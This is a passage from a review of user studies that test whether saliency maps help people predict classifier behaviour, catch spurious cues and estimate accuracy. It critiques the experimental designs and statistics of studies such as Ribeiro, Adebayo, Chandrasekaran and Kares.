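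But the graph had a large advantage. It showed the network's confidence for several blacked-out versions of the photograph in the question, while the maps contained no such numbers. The two answer options were not among these versions, but a participant could find versions similar to the options and compare their numbers. The result shows that people can use measured examples to predict closely related cases, but it doesn't show that they learned anything they could apply to another photograph.

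Another 40 students tested reduced versions of the display. Scores fell significantly when the researchers removed the clicking, and also when they kept only the top combinations. Without the clicking, the graph still beat both kinds of map, so highlighting the relevant parts can't explain all of its advantage. The study used only ten photographs, and a heatmap may do better on pairs where one copy hides much more of the marked region than the other.

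### Human attention as the key

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, used human opinion, rather than the model's dependence on features, as the right answer. They asked crowd workers to outline the areas of a picture, or select the words of a text, that best represented its class. Ten people marked each item, and the researchers combined their answers into a graded mask that gives more weight to areas chosen by more people. The collection covers 1,100 pictures and 400 texts.

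A saliency map's score is 1 minus its average pixel-by-pixel difference from the human mask. Once the masks exist, anyone can score a new attribution method without recruiting more people. Mohseni and colleagues say that the score does not measure fidelity to the model, and they assume the maps are faithful.

To correct for unsteady hands, they deleted from the masks everything the workers had marked outside the object's exact outline. The answer key therefore never includes the background, so a faithful map of the snow classifier would score poorly.

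The researchers also had 200 people rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10 for how well "the AI" was explaining the animal. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the scores from the human masks and at 0.27 with scores from plain outlines of the animal. People evidently care about some parts of an animal more than others, often the face. But the human-mask scores account for only about 18 percent of the variation in ratings, so the benchmark is a weak substitute for asking people what they think of a map.

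The raters also differed systematically from the key. They penalised maps that missed part of the animal more than maps that also highlighted background, and they rated LIME's blocky patches lower than Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps. Mohseni and colleagues interpret both as user biases. The leniency towards background is more worrying if the purpose is to find flaws, because the model's attention to the background is often what a viewer should notice.

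### How people misread highlighted words

People may name the wrong features because they misread the map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how accurately people read maps by treating the shading as the correct answer. Each of 50 crowd workers saw 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shading was random and there was no actual model, so workers could not do well by guessing how a sensible model would behave.

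If people simply read the colour, only the colour should affect the 7,500 ratings. It did have by far the largest effect, but several other things also shifted the ratings:

- Longer words received higher ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they have a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- Words with strong positive or negative sentiment received higher ratings, as if people were partly reporting what they themselves found important.
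- Ratings rose over the course of the session.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the other words in the sentence.

One worker gave a strongly shaded full stop a rating of only 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why it would matter. Nguyen's crowd workers may also have discounted the highlighting when it marked "thank" and "mail" as signs of a Christian message.

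A repeat of the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order. Another repeat, with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores, confirmed the effects of word length and rank. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length and order on sentences from Wikipedia. Word length is therefore the best-supported source of distortion, while the effect of sentiment appeared in only one of Schuff and colleagues' three studies.

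Some of these effects are easy to fix. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar above each word, word length no longer affected the ratings, because every bar had the same width. Most of the other effects remained. Adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted errors removed the drift over the session but introduced a new distortion related to word length.

These errors are small compared with the effect of colour, and they alone can't explain a result like the one for cabs and captions. An experiment could separate the two sources of error by scoring each answer against both the map and the model. A participant whose answer matches the map but not the model has read a misleading map correctly, while one whose answer doesn't match the map has misread or distrusted it.

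### How the drawing changes the judgement

The appearance of a photograph's heatmap also affects what people take from it. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, a 2023 conference paper, tested this with Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50. In each of 60 trials, participants saw an outlined object and nine versions of one saliency map, drawn with different display settings. They selected every version they thought captured the object. Thirty people saw heatmaps, 30 saw contour lines and 30 saw masks that showed each pixel as either marked or unmarked.

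The researchers deliberately chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly. People accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when a map extended beyond the object and 2.4 when it covered too little. This agrees with the ratings Mohseni and colleagues collected. The preference for maps that covered too much was stronger for heatmaps and contours than for masks, perhaps because people can dismiss a faintly coloured area as unimportant but have no reason to dismiss part of a mask.

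As the overlap between map and object increased, the number of accepted versions rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. Two user studies of the same attribution method and network could therefore reach different conclusions because one used heatmaps and the other used masks.

Participants in this study judged whether the map fitted the object, not which features the network had used, so their answers could not be right or wrong about the network. But their tendency to accept maps that cover extra area could easily carry over to a search for flaws. If a heatmap covers both the husky and the snow around it, a viewer may see that the dog is marked, accept the map and never consider the snow.

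## Choosing between models and rejecting faulty ones

A developer deciding whether to release a classifier has to judge the whole model. Experimenters study this judgement by showing participants a sample of a model's predictions, with or without saliency maps, and asking for a single assessment of the model. A participant who spots every wrong prediction in the sample may still approve a faulty model, because a model can classify all of those pictures correctly for a reason that will fail on others.

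### Two classifiers for religious texts

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world. Both sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist. The researchers trained one on the original messages and the other on a version from which they had removed many features that would be useless elsewhere. They tested both on 1,638 web pages about religion.

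| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup messages would pick the worse classifier. The workers saw six messages, with up to six important words marked for each classifier. Either LIME or a simpler method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, picked the words. The messages were either random or chosen by a program to cover many important words without repetition. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers. All four groups were good at identifying the cleaned classifier, and the group with LIME and the chosen messages did best.

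No group saw the messages and predictions without the marked words. This omission matters less here than in most studies, because guessing would be right half the time and the predictions on newsgroup messages made the wrong classifier look better. The larger limitation is that the fault is easy to recognise. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier treats "Posting" and "Host" as evidence about religion. The experiment doesn't show that people would reject a classifier for relying on a word that sounds relevant but isn't.

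### Huskies, wolves and the missing comparison

The same paper's best-known demonstration used the snow classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

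Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

All the students saw the explanations, so the study has no control group that looked at the pictures twice without them. A second look can help by itself, and students who are asked the same question again may think they should change their first answer. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 12 to 25, especially since the later prediction task with huskies and wolves, which did have a no-map group, also showed a large benefit.

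The fall in trust is weaker evidence. Every student judged a bad classifier, so a student who had only become more suspicious of classifiers in general would count as a success. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed to test a sound classifier too and find that trust in it did not fall.

### A dog-breed classifier for sale

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, included a sound model. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 percent reported some experience with machine learning. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's label and a saliency map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to be sold. They then explained their rating by picking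 one of four prepared answers or writing their own.

The model was a ResNet-50 that distinguished ten breeds. Besides the normal version, participants judged four faulty conditions:

- **Random labels:** the researchers had shuffled the labels of the training pictures.
- **Reset top layer:** they had replaced the weights of the last layer with random ones.
- **Unfamiliar breeds:** the model was sound but had to label breeds it had never been trained on.
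- **Backgrounds:** in the training pictures, each breed always appeared in front of the same scene, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and blue sky for the Chihuahua.

The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The table gives the median rating for the three conditions where the paper prints it, with the mean in brackets where available.

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
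|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

One mean and its median can't both be right. If the median is 2, at least half of the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean must be at least 1.5. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in the last row are probably swapped.

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on random labels and the one with the reset layer, and they did not recommend the model tested on unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, they gave the models' wrong labels as their main reason and rarely mentioned the maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions and rely primarily on the predictions.

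Relying on the labels was sensible, though, because participants had a short guide to the breeds and could reject a model that labelled a beagle "pug", whatever the map looked like. The maps might not have helped with the labelling fault anyway. In a separate test with a network that told birds from dogs, the researchers compared maps of training pictures with correct and incorrect labels and found them much alike, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. These conditions show that people overlook maps when they have better evidence, but they don't test whether people can use maps without it. The researchers add that people might rely less on labels in a field they know nothing about.

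The background condition is a better test because it used pictures with the planted backgrounds, which this model presumably labeled correctly. Participants therefore had to notice the fault without seeing wrong labels. With every kind of map, most participants said their reason was that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The mean rating was 1.5 points lower than the normal model's with the plain gradient and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad. With Integrated Gradients it was 0.2 points higher, so people with those maps could not tell the faulty model from the sound one.

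Adebayo and colleagues rightly stress that participants were unsure about this model and that some still recommended it, but the gaps for the other two methods are large on a five-point scale, and I think the paper's summary understates them. The study again had no group without maps, and a tester who noticed that every Chihuahua stood in front of blue sky could have become suspicious from the photographs alone. This can't easily explain the whole result, because the same suspicion should have lowered the ratings with Integrated Gradients too.

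Those maps also lowered the normal model's rating by about a point compared with the others. A tester can evidently reject a good model because its map looks wrong.

### When nobody mentions the cue

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it, like the backgrounds above. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people find such a cue when nobody has told them to look for one. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

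The researchers tested whether a network relied on a cue by adding the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if this changed its prediction to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class.

In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen subset of participants about possible spurious cues. This time, a control condition showed only the model's predictions. The other conditions showed SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

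| Shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who had not been told about the spurious signal, because none led them to conclusively reject the model that relied on it. Only TCAV led people who had been told about the signal to reject that model conclusively.

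This is a strict standard. Among people who had not been told about cues, those who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model a point lower than those who saw only predictions, a difference the paper marks as significant. They rated the normal model no lower, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt. But a median of 3 means that the typical tester was undecided, which is unlikely to stop a release. One-point differences between medians also need caution, because people who were told about cues and saw only predictions rated the spurious model a point above the normal one, which is hard to explain except by chance.

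If researchers give participants a hint about the cue, their study can overstate how useful the maps are. A map can reveal that a model relies on a hospital tag only if the X-ray contains the tag and the map explains the class that the tag goes with. If 2 percent of the X-rays have a tag, an engineer who inspects 30 random maps has a 45 percent chance of seeing at least one tagged X-ray, while an engineer who already suspects the tag can pick one immediately. The engineer who suspects the tag also has to check only one spot on the map, rather than notice that the tag matters among everything else that is marked.

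A hint can also produce false alarms. The researchers compared maps of tagged dog pictures with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was between 0.71 and 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, depending on the attribution method, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for normal networks, which ignored it. A participant told to look for the tag would find it marked in both cases. In a study with only faulty models, reporting the tag would always count as a success.

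Telling people about cues lowered the spurious model's median rating with TCAV but not with SmoothGrad. It also lowered the normal model's rating in two of the four conditions, as one would expect if the warning made people more suspicious in general. The maps were poor at showing cues with no clear outline. When the cue was a blurred background, their similarity to the ideal map was at most 0.35 even in pictures that contained the blur, so a hint would have been little help.

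Whether any type of explanation can help testers detect unknown spurious correlations is still an open question. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses an automatic measure to argue that some may be effective. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not that a tester would notice it.

### A map built to reveal the answer

If maps fail to help in a test like this, the attribution method may be poor, or people may be unable to use even a good map for the task. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) added an artificial map, called an oracle, to tell these possibilities apart. The study recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience, excluded one, and gave everyone two tasks.

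In the model selection task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correctly labelled pictures, and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks labelled as trains or buses. Participants studied 32 pictures with both networks' predictions and confidence. They then judged which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new pictures, and answered three questions about which one a company should deploy.

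In the other task, counterfactual simulation, participants saw a picture, the correctly trained network's prediction, and a copy of the picture with a large blurred rectangle. They had to say whether the prediction would change.

There were seven groups of about six people. One group saw no maps. The other groups saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle maps, either on the examples only or on both the examples and the test pictures.

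| Maps | Model selection | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without maps. The group with SmoothGrad on every picture came closest to a significant difference, doing worse at model selection (p = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083).

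The researchers drew the oracle maps using fixed rules instead of an attribution method. For model selection, if a network detected a train or bus, its map marked a vehicle, or a rectangular region if the picture had no vehicle. If it detected neither, its map marked another object. When the networks agreed, both maps marked the same object, more brightly for the more confident network. Anyone who worked out these rules could tell the answer for each picture from the two maps. For the blurring task, the oracle gave only the general hint that blurring could change a positive answer to a negative one, but not the reverse.

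People who had the oracle on the test pictures still got almost a quarter of the model selection answers wrong. A better attribution method could not have prevented this, because the oracle already gave them the information they needed. The task was difficult because participants had to discover the rules from 32 examples, and the obvious rule, choosing the network whose map marks the vehicle, is right when the picture shows a train but wrong when it shows a car. Even a perfectly faithful attribution method could easily have produced a null result here, so the null results for Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are weak evidence about either method.

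The study also had little statistical power. The paper's margins of error, about 10 points, correspond to treating some 90 answers from six people as independent, so they are too narrow. Even if the answers were independent, the oracle's 8-point gain in model selection would be compatible with anything from a 5-point loss to a 21-point gain. The result shows that people fell well short of using the oracle fully, but it can't show that the oracle was useless.

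Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the networks behaved. In model selection, 5 of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned false detections of cars or other vehicles, compared with 1 of 6 without maps and 3 of 24 with real maps. In the blurring task, the maps seem to have hindered participants. Five of the 6 people without maps noticed that negative answers never changed, but only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. Although the groups were small, a gap that large would occur in only about two in a thousand studies if maps made no difference. Participants with maps on every picture tended to describe how they read each one, so some may have missed the simple pattern across pictures.

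### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Participants in these experiments make a judgment from a fixed display, but developers looking for a bug can investigate further. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied which explanations would help developers at each step, first through a formative study and then by designing tools with practitioners. The developers used both visual and textual explanations, switching between them in no standard order as they ran queries and explored. Balayn and colleagues conclude that developers need interactive interfaces that guide them and offer diverse explanations.

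A saliency map can help developers choose or reject models even if it doesn't justify a decision by itself. If it marks the corner of an X-ray, the developer can suspect the hospital tag, paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how often the model's answer changes. A false alarm wastes only a few minutes, and the danger is that the developer skips the check. Müller cites the same study as evidence that saliency maps can bias people who misinterpret how relevant a feature is.

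Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could use explanations to improve a classifier. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations for the worse of the two religion classifiers and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds in all. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy improved on the web pages, which the workers never saw. No group deleted words without LIME's help, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the explanations.

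## Estimating how often a classifier is right

To decide how far to rely on a model, people need a rough idea of how often it is right. Experimenters can ask participants for a percentage, or ask them to predict whether the model will be right on each item and count how often they say yes. In Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), *It Takes Two to Tango*, 88 crowd workers made such item-by-item predictions about an AI, knowing only that it answered questions about images. They expected it to be right 75.5 percent of the time, but it was right 61.5 percent of the time. People may therefore overestimate a model's accuracy by 14 percentage points before they see any explanations.

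### Practice helped, maps did not

The follow-up, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), tested whether practice or explanations improve people's predictions about a model. The visual question answering (VQA) model, from 2016, took a photograph and a question, such as "What room is this?", and picked one of 1,000 possible answers. In one task, workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. In the other, they predicted the answer itself.

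Each of the 280 workers saw only one question, asked about 100 photographs. The first 50 were for practice and the rest were the test. Some workers received feedback after every practice prediction. In the second task, the researchers paired questions with random photographs, so a worker might have to predict what colour the model would give for an umbrella when the photograph had no umbrella in it.

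| | Will the answer be correct? | What will the answer be? |
|---|---|---|
| Same response every time | 58.3% ("correct") | 13.4% ("no") |
| The model's most common answer to each question | | 31.4% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Without feedback, workers did only 4 points better than someone who always predicts success. With feedback, they improved by 13 points on the first task and 30 on the second. They learned, for instance, that the model nearly always answered "no" to "Is it raining?" and gave times such as "daytime" instead of clock times.

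Practice had to resemble the test to help, though. In the 2017 version, some workers practised on groups of 4 to 16 photographs for which the model had given the same answer. They were right 68.7 percent of the time during practice, but only 41.6 percent when tested on single photographs.

Other workers saw one of three explanations. One was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without their names. Another was a set of attention maps showing how much weight the model gave to each part of the photograph and each word of the question. The third was a Grad-CAM heatmap for the top answer. None made a significant difference on either task, whether workers had the explanation throughout, with feedback, had both only during practice, or had the explanation only in the test and no feedback.

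In the 2017 version, which reports the same main figures, each group had only 14 workers, two for each question. Even if all workers had been equally skilled, groups of that size, with 50 predictions per worker, could reliably reveal only gains of about 6 or 7 points or more. The experiment is good evidence that the explanations did not help as much as feedback, but they may have helped a little.

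The confidence chart was little help in predicting failures. A program that applied one threshold to the model's confidence in its top answer was right 60 percent of the time, hardly better than always predicting success. This may be why maps did no worse than confidence here, although Müller found maps worse in most such comparisons.

The Grad-CAM maps did contain some information about errors. A program that used the question and the photograph to predict whether the model would answer correctly was right 65 percent of the time, and one that used the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73 percent. But these programs learned from tens of thousands of examples, while workers had 50. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

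### Ranking what a model is good at

Maps worked better when people had to compare a model's strengths. In Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, participants watched a model answer 100 questions in blocks of four, with one question each about an action, an attribute, an object and a count. After each block, they ranked the four types by how well the model seemed to handle them. Everyone saw the model's top five answers and their probabilities, and half saw its attention map first.

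The study tested an older and a newer model, with ten people per group. By the end, people's rankings for the older model correlated with the true order at 0.76 without maps and 0.81 with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). For the newer model, the correlations were 0.61 without maps and 0.92 with them.

The second gain is large, but the reported p-value of 0.000000037 is hard to believe with ten people per group. The test presumably treated each person's successive rankings as independent. A person can also rank the question types perfectly without knowing how accurate the model is. The newer model was right on 88 percent of the action questions and 60 percent of the counting questions. Someone who guessed 95 and 90 percent would have ranked the two correctly but overestimated the model's accuracy on counting questions by 30 points.

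### Three images for each class

Kares and colleagues asked graduates in information and communication technology to estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, how often a ResNet50 classifier was right on each of 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Each participant saw Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME maps. For each class, participants saw three images with their maps and gave their estimate. They then judged which of six further images, shown without maps, the model would classify correctly.

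The methods section gives 168 participants after exclusions, while the abstract and results tables give 166. The difference is unexplained but too small to affect the conclusions.

| Maps | Average error of the accuracy estimates | Wrong judgements on the six images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

The Grad-CAM group's estimates were significantly better than those of the guided backpropagation group (by 2.2 points, p = 0.03) and the LIME group (by 3.2 points). On the six images, the Grad-CAM group did significantly better than the LIME group but not the guided backpropagation group. The guided backpropagation and LIME groups did not differ significantly on either task.

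Participants did not notice these differences. Trust in the maps, trust in the classifier and satisfaction with the explanations were about the same in all three groups, and average satisfaction was close to 4 out of 5. After two practice rounds, 96 percent of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps.

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that guided backpropagation would do best on both the ratings and the tasks, because they believed that human perception favours edges over surfaces. They later decided that the literature on this was more mixed than they had thought, and they replaced the hypothesis with open questions in the published paper, disclosing the change in a footnote. The change doesn't invalidate the comparison, but they hadn't predicted Grad-CAM's advantage, and its smaller margin has a p-value of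 0.03, uncorrected for the number of comparisons.

The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM. Its heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's maps showed the photograph only faintly and guided backpropagation's maps did not show it at all. Every group could see the original photograph above the map, but the LIME and guided backpropagation groups had to match the two by eye. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the result.

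A larger problem is that every group saw maps, so the study can't show that any of the three methods helps. A group that saw only the three photographs might have been off by 25 points on average, which would mean all three methods helped, or by 15 points, which would mean all three made people's estimates worse. The paper nevertheless says its findings indicate that Grad-CAM helps users understand classifiers.

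### What a constant guess would score

Without a no-map group, the results can still be compared with a participant who ignores the maps and gives the same estimate for every class. If $e_i$ is the estimate for class $i$ and $a_i$ is the true accuracy, the average error is

$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} |e_i - a_i|.$$

Suppose the true accuracies of the 12 classes are 96, 92, 90, 88, 84, 80, 78, 74, 70, 62, 54 and 44 percent. Someone who answers "80 percent" every time is off by an average of 12.3 points, well below the Grad-CAM group's 18.1. Any other fixed answer from 63 to 93 percent would also give an average error below 18 points.

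In the same example, a participant who estimates every class exactly 20 points too low has an average error of 20 points. This participant knows which classes are harder for the classifier, yet has a larger error than the one who answers "80" without looking. Average error therefore depends both on how well participants judge the classifier's overall accuracy and on how well they tell its strong classes from its weak ones. A saliency map can be expected to help much only with the second, and the correlation between each participant's estimates and the true accuracies would measure that ability better.

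The classifier's accuracy may have varied more across the real classes than across these invented ones. If it were right 95 percent of the time on six classes and 35 percent on the other six, the best constant guess would be off by 30 points, and an error of 18 would be impressive. Kares and colleagues report neither the true accuracies nor the average estimates, so readers can't tell which case applies.

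The judgements on the six images raise the same problem. The paper describes error rates of 37 to 40 percent as slightly better than chance, which assumes that chance is 50 percent. In the invented example, the classifier is right on 76 percent of pictures overall, so a participant who called every picture "correct" would be wrong on only about 24 percent of randomly chosen pictures. Readers can't interpret the reported rates without knowing how many of the 72 images the classifier got right, and the paper doesn't give this number.

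### How much three images can show

Even people who knew whether the classifier was right on each of the three images would have learned little about its accuracy on the class. If its true accuracy is 80 percent, it will get all three right 51 percent of the time, two right 38 percent of the time, and one or none right otherwise. Someone who uses the share it got right as their estimate will answer 100, 67, 33 or 0 percent and be off by about 20 points on average, which is roughly the error that Kares and colleagues found. Three right out of three is compatible with any true accuracy from about 30 percent upwards. Estimating an accuracy of 80 percent to within 10 points would take about 60 images.

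A map could in principle reveal more than a count of right and wrong answers does, such as that the classifier relies on snow. But three photographs are also a poor guide to how common snow is in the class, so the task leaves little room for a good map to improve users' estimates. Differences of 2 or 3 points between methods may be small because the maps are about equally informative, or because no map of three images could have helped much.

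### Seven automatic metrics

Kares and colleagues also scored the maps with seven automatic metrics and tested whether better scores went with better estimates. Deletion, Insertion and Monotonicity measure faithfulness. Insertion adds pixels back to a blurred picture, starting with the most important. Monotonicity measures how closely the map's values track the rise in the class probability as pixels return. Average sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly, so a low value should be better. Entropy complexity and sparseness measure how concentrated a map is. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map that falls inside a human-drawn box around the object.

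Guided backpropagation had the best average on four of the seven metrics, although people estimated accuracy better with Grad-CAM. Within each group, the researchers then compared the metric scores of each class's maps with the size of participants' errors on that class. In the table, "expected" means that better-scoring maps went with significantly smaller errors, and "opposite" means they went with significantly larger ones.

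| Metric | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | no clear link | expected | expected |
| Insertion | no clear link | no clear link | opposite |
| Monotonicity | no clear link | opposite | no clear link |
| Average sensitivity | opposite | no clear link | opposite |
| Entropy complexity | opposite | expected | no clear link |
| Sparseness | no clear link | opposite | opposite |
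| Energy pointing game | expected | expected | no clear link |

Of the 12 significant results, five had the expected sign and seven had the opposite one. Kares and colleagues conclude that such metrics can't replace user studies, with the possible exceptions of Deletion and the energy pointing game, and only for some methods. Colin and colleagues had also found that faithfulness scores were a poor guide to usefulness.

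The two opposite results for sparseness may come from a mistake about whether high or low scores are better. The paper treats low scores as more concise, which would make Grad-CAM's broad heatmaps the most concise of the three and guided backpropagation's thin lines the least. Entropy complexity ranks the three methods in the reverse order. The usual sparseness score, a Gini index, is higher for more concentrated maps. If the researchers used that score, both results have the expected sign, making the total seven expected and five opposite.

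It is doubtful that any of these links would hold for other classes. Each group had about 55 people, who together made more than 600 estimates, but there were only 12 classes and so only 12 different values of each metric. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If one class was hard to estimate for some unrelated reason, such as an unusually low accuracy, all 55 people would have made a large error on it, and the analysis would have treated those errors as 55 separate pieces of evidence about the metric. With 12 independent points, a correlation has to be above about 0.58 or below about -0.58 to be significant. An analysis that ignores differences between classes would be expected to produce a scatter of significant results with conflicting signs.

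The results for the energy pointing game made the most sense. When the share of a Grad-CAM map inside the box was 10 percentage points higher, the average error was 1.4 points smaller, and with guided backpropagation it was 1.8 points smaller. But the instructions may have produced this link. Participants read that a map highlighting an animal's distinctive features suggests the classifier is working well, while one highlighting unrelated areas could mean it performs poorly. Anyone who failed a quiz on this twice could not take part. Maps that fit the object would therefore have raised people's estimates, and if the classifier did well on most of the 12 classes, higher estimates would have been closer to the truth even if the maps contained no information about accuracy.

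### Estimates depend on where the map falls

The rule that participants learned can make their estimates too low or too high. The classifier that recognises wolves by the snow would be almost perfect on a collection in which every wolf stands on snow, but people who saw its maps would give it a low estimate. Guided backpropagation can produce maps that look as neat for a network with random weights as for a trained one, so a participant who takes well-placed lines as a sign of quality could give a useless network a high estimate.

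Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, measured this influence using highlights that did not come from a classifier. Sixty students reviewed 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right either 70 or 95 percent of the time. One group saw no highlights. Another saw red boxes that the researchers had drawn on distinguishing features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes on the background or on plain patches of fur. Cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, so participants could see for themselves how often the labels were right.

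Afterwards, participants estimated the classifier's accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. They also predicted whether the classifier would be right on each of 50 new pictures, shown without labels or highlights, and the researchers used the share of "yes" answers as a second estimate. On both measures, people who had seen badly placed boxes gave significantly lower estimates than people who had seen no boxes, although both groups had seen the classifier get the same number of pictures right. Well-placed boxes did not raise estimates above those of the group without boxes.

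This experiment had the control group that the 2025 study lacked, and it suggests that a poor-looking map lowers people's estimates more than a good-looking one raises them. The evidence about good-looking maps is weaker. With only 20 people for each kind of highlighting, a modest rise could have gone unnoticed, and when the classifier was right 95 percent of the time, estimates had little room to rise. Participants had also just seen 40 labels that they could check, so an attractive map could have more influence where people have little other evidence about a classifier's accuracy, as in the study by Kares and colleagues.

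Written explanations can raise people's opinion of a model. In *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), 160 people rated systems that answered questions about images. Half saw only the answers, and the other half also saw a one-sentence explanation. For some items, the researchers had secretly given the system a black-and-white version of the image and chosen cases where this made it answer wrongly. Explanations generally raised ratings of the system's competence, whether it had received the image in colour or in black and white. Similarly, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports that people were consistently more confident in their predictions about a system when they saw explanations.

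Neither result shows that saliency maps inflate estimates of accuracy. The 2025 data could help to settle this, because each participant gave 12 percentages that could be too high or too low, but the published analysis uses only the size of each error, not its direction. Averaging each group's signed errors would show whether people with guided backpropagation maps did worse because the crisp outlines led them to overestimate accuracy, or because they found the maps hard to read and guessed.

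## What the designs have in common and where they differ

All of these experiments score people's answers against an answer key and compare the scores with those from another condition. They differ in where the key comes from and in what could raise the scores besides understanding the model.

| Task | Map on the test item? | Correct answer | Strongest control so far | What a better score with maps shows | What else could produce it |
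|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output after studying examples | No | The model's output | No map, and a map of eye-catching regions | People learned something about the model that holds for new inputs | Giving the commonest answer more often |
| Predict the output with the map in view | Yes | The model's output | Random highlighting | People can infer the output from the map | Leakage |
| Predict the effect of an edit | Usually only on the original | The output for the edited input | No map | People know how the output depends on the edited part | A second try at the same items |
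| Guess the label from the map | The map is the item | A chosen class, the true label or the model's wrong label | Regions marked by people | People recognise what the map marks | The map outlines an object, whether or not the model used it |
| Judge a shown prediction | Yes | Whether the prediction is true | Confidence alone, and a map of eye-catching regions | People separate correct from wrong predictions better | Acceptance bias, with a favourable mix of items |
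| Name the important features | Varies | Features that change the output when altered | Pictures sorted by the model's score | People learned what the output depends on | Repeating whatever the map highlights |
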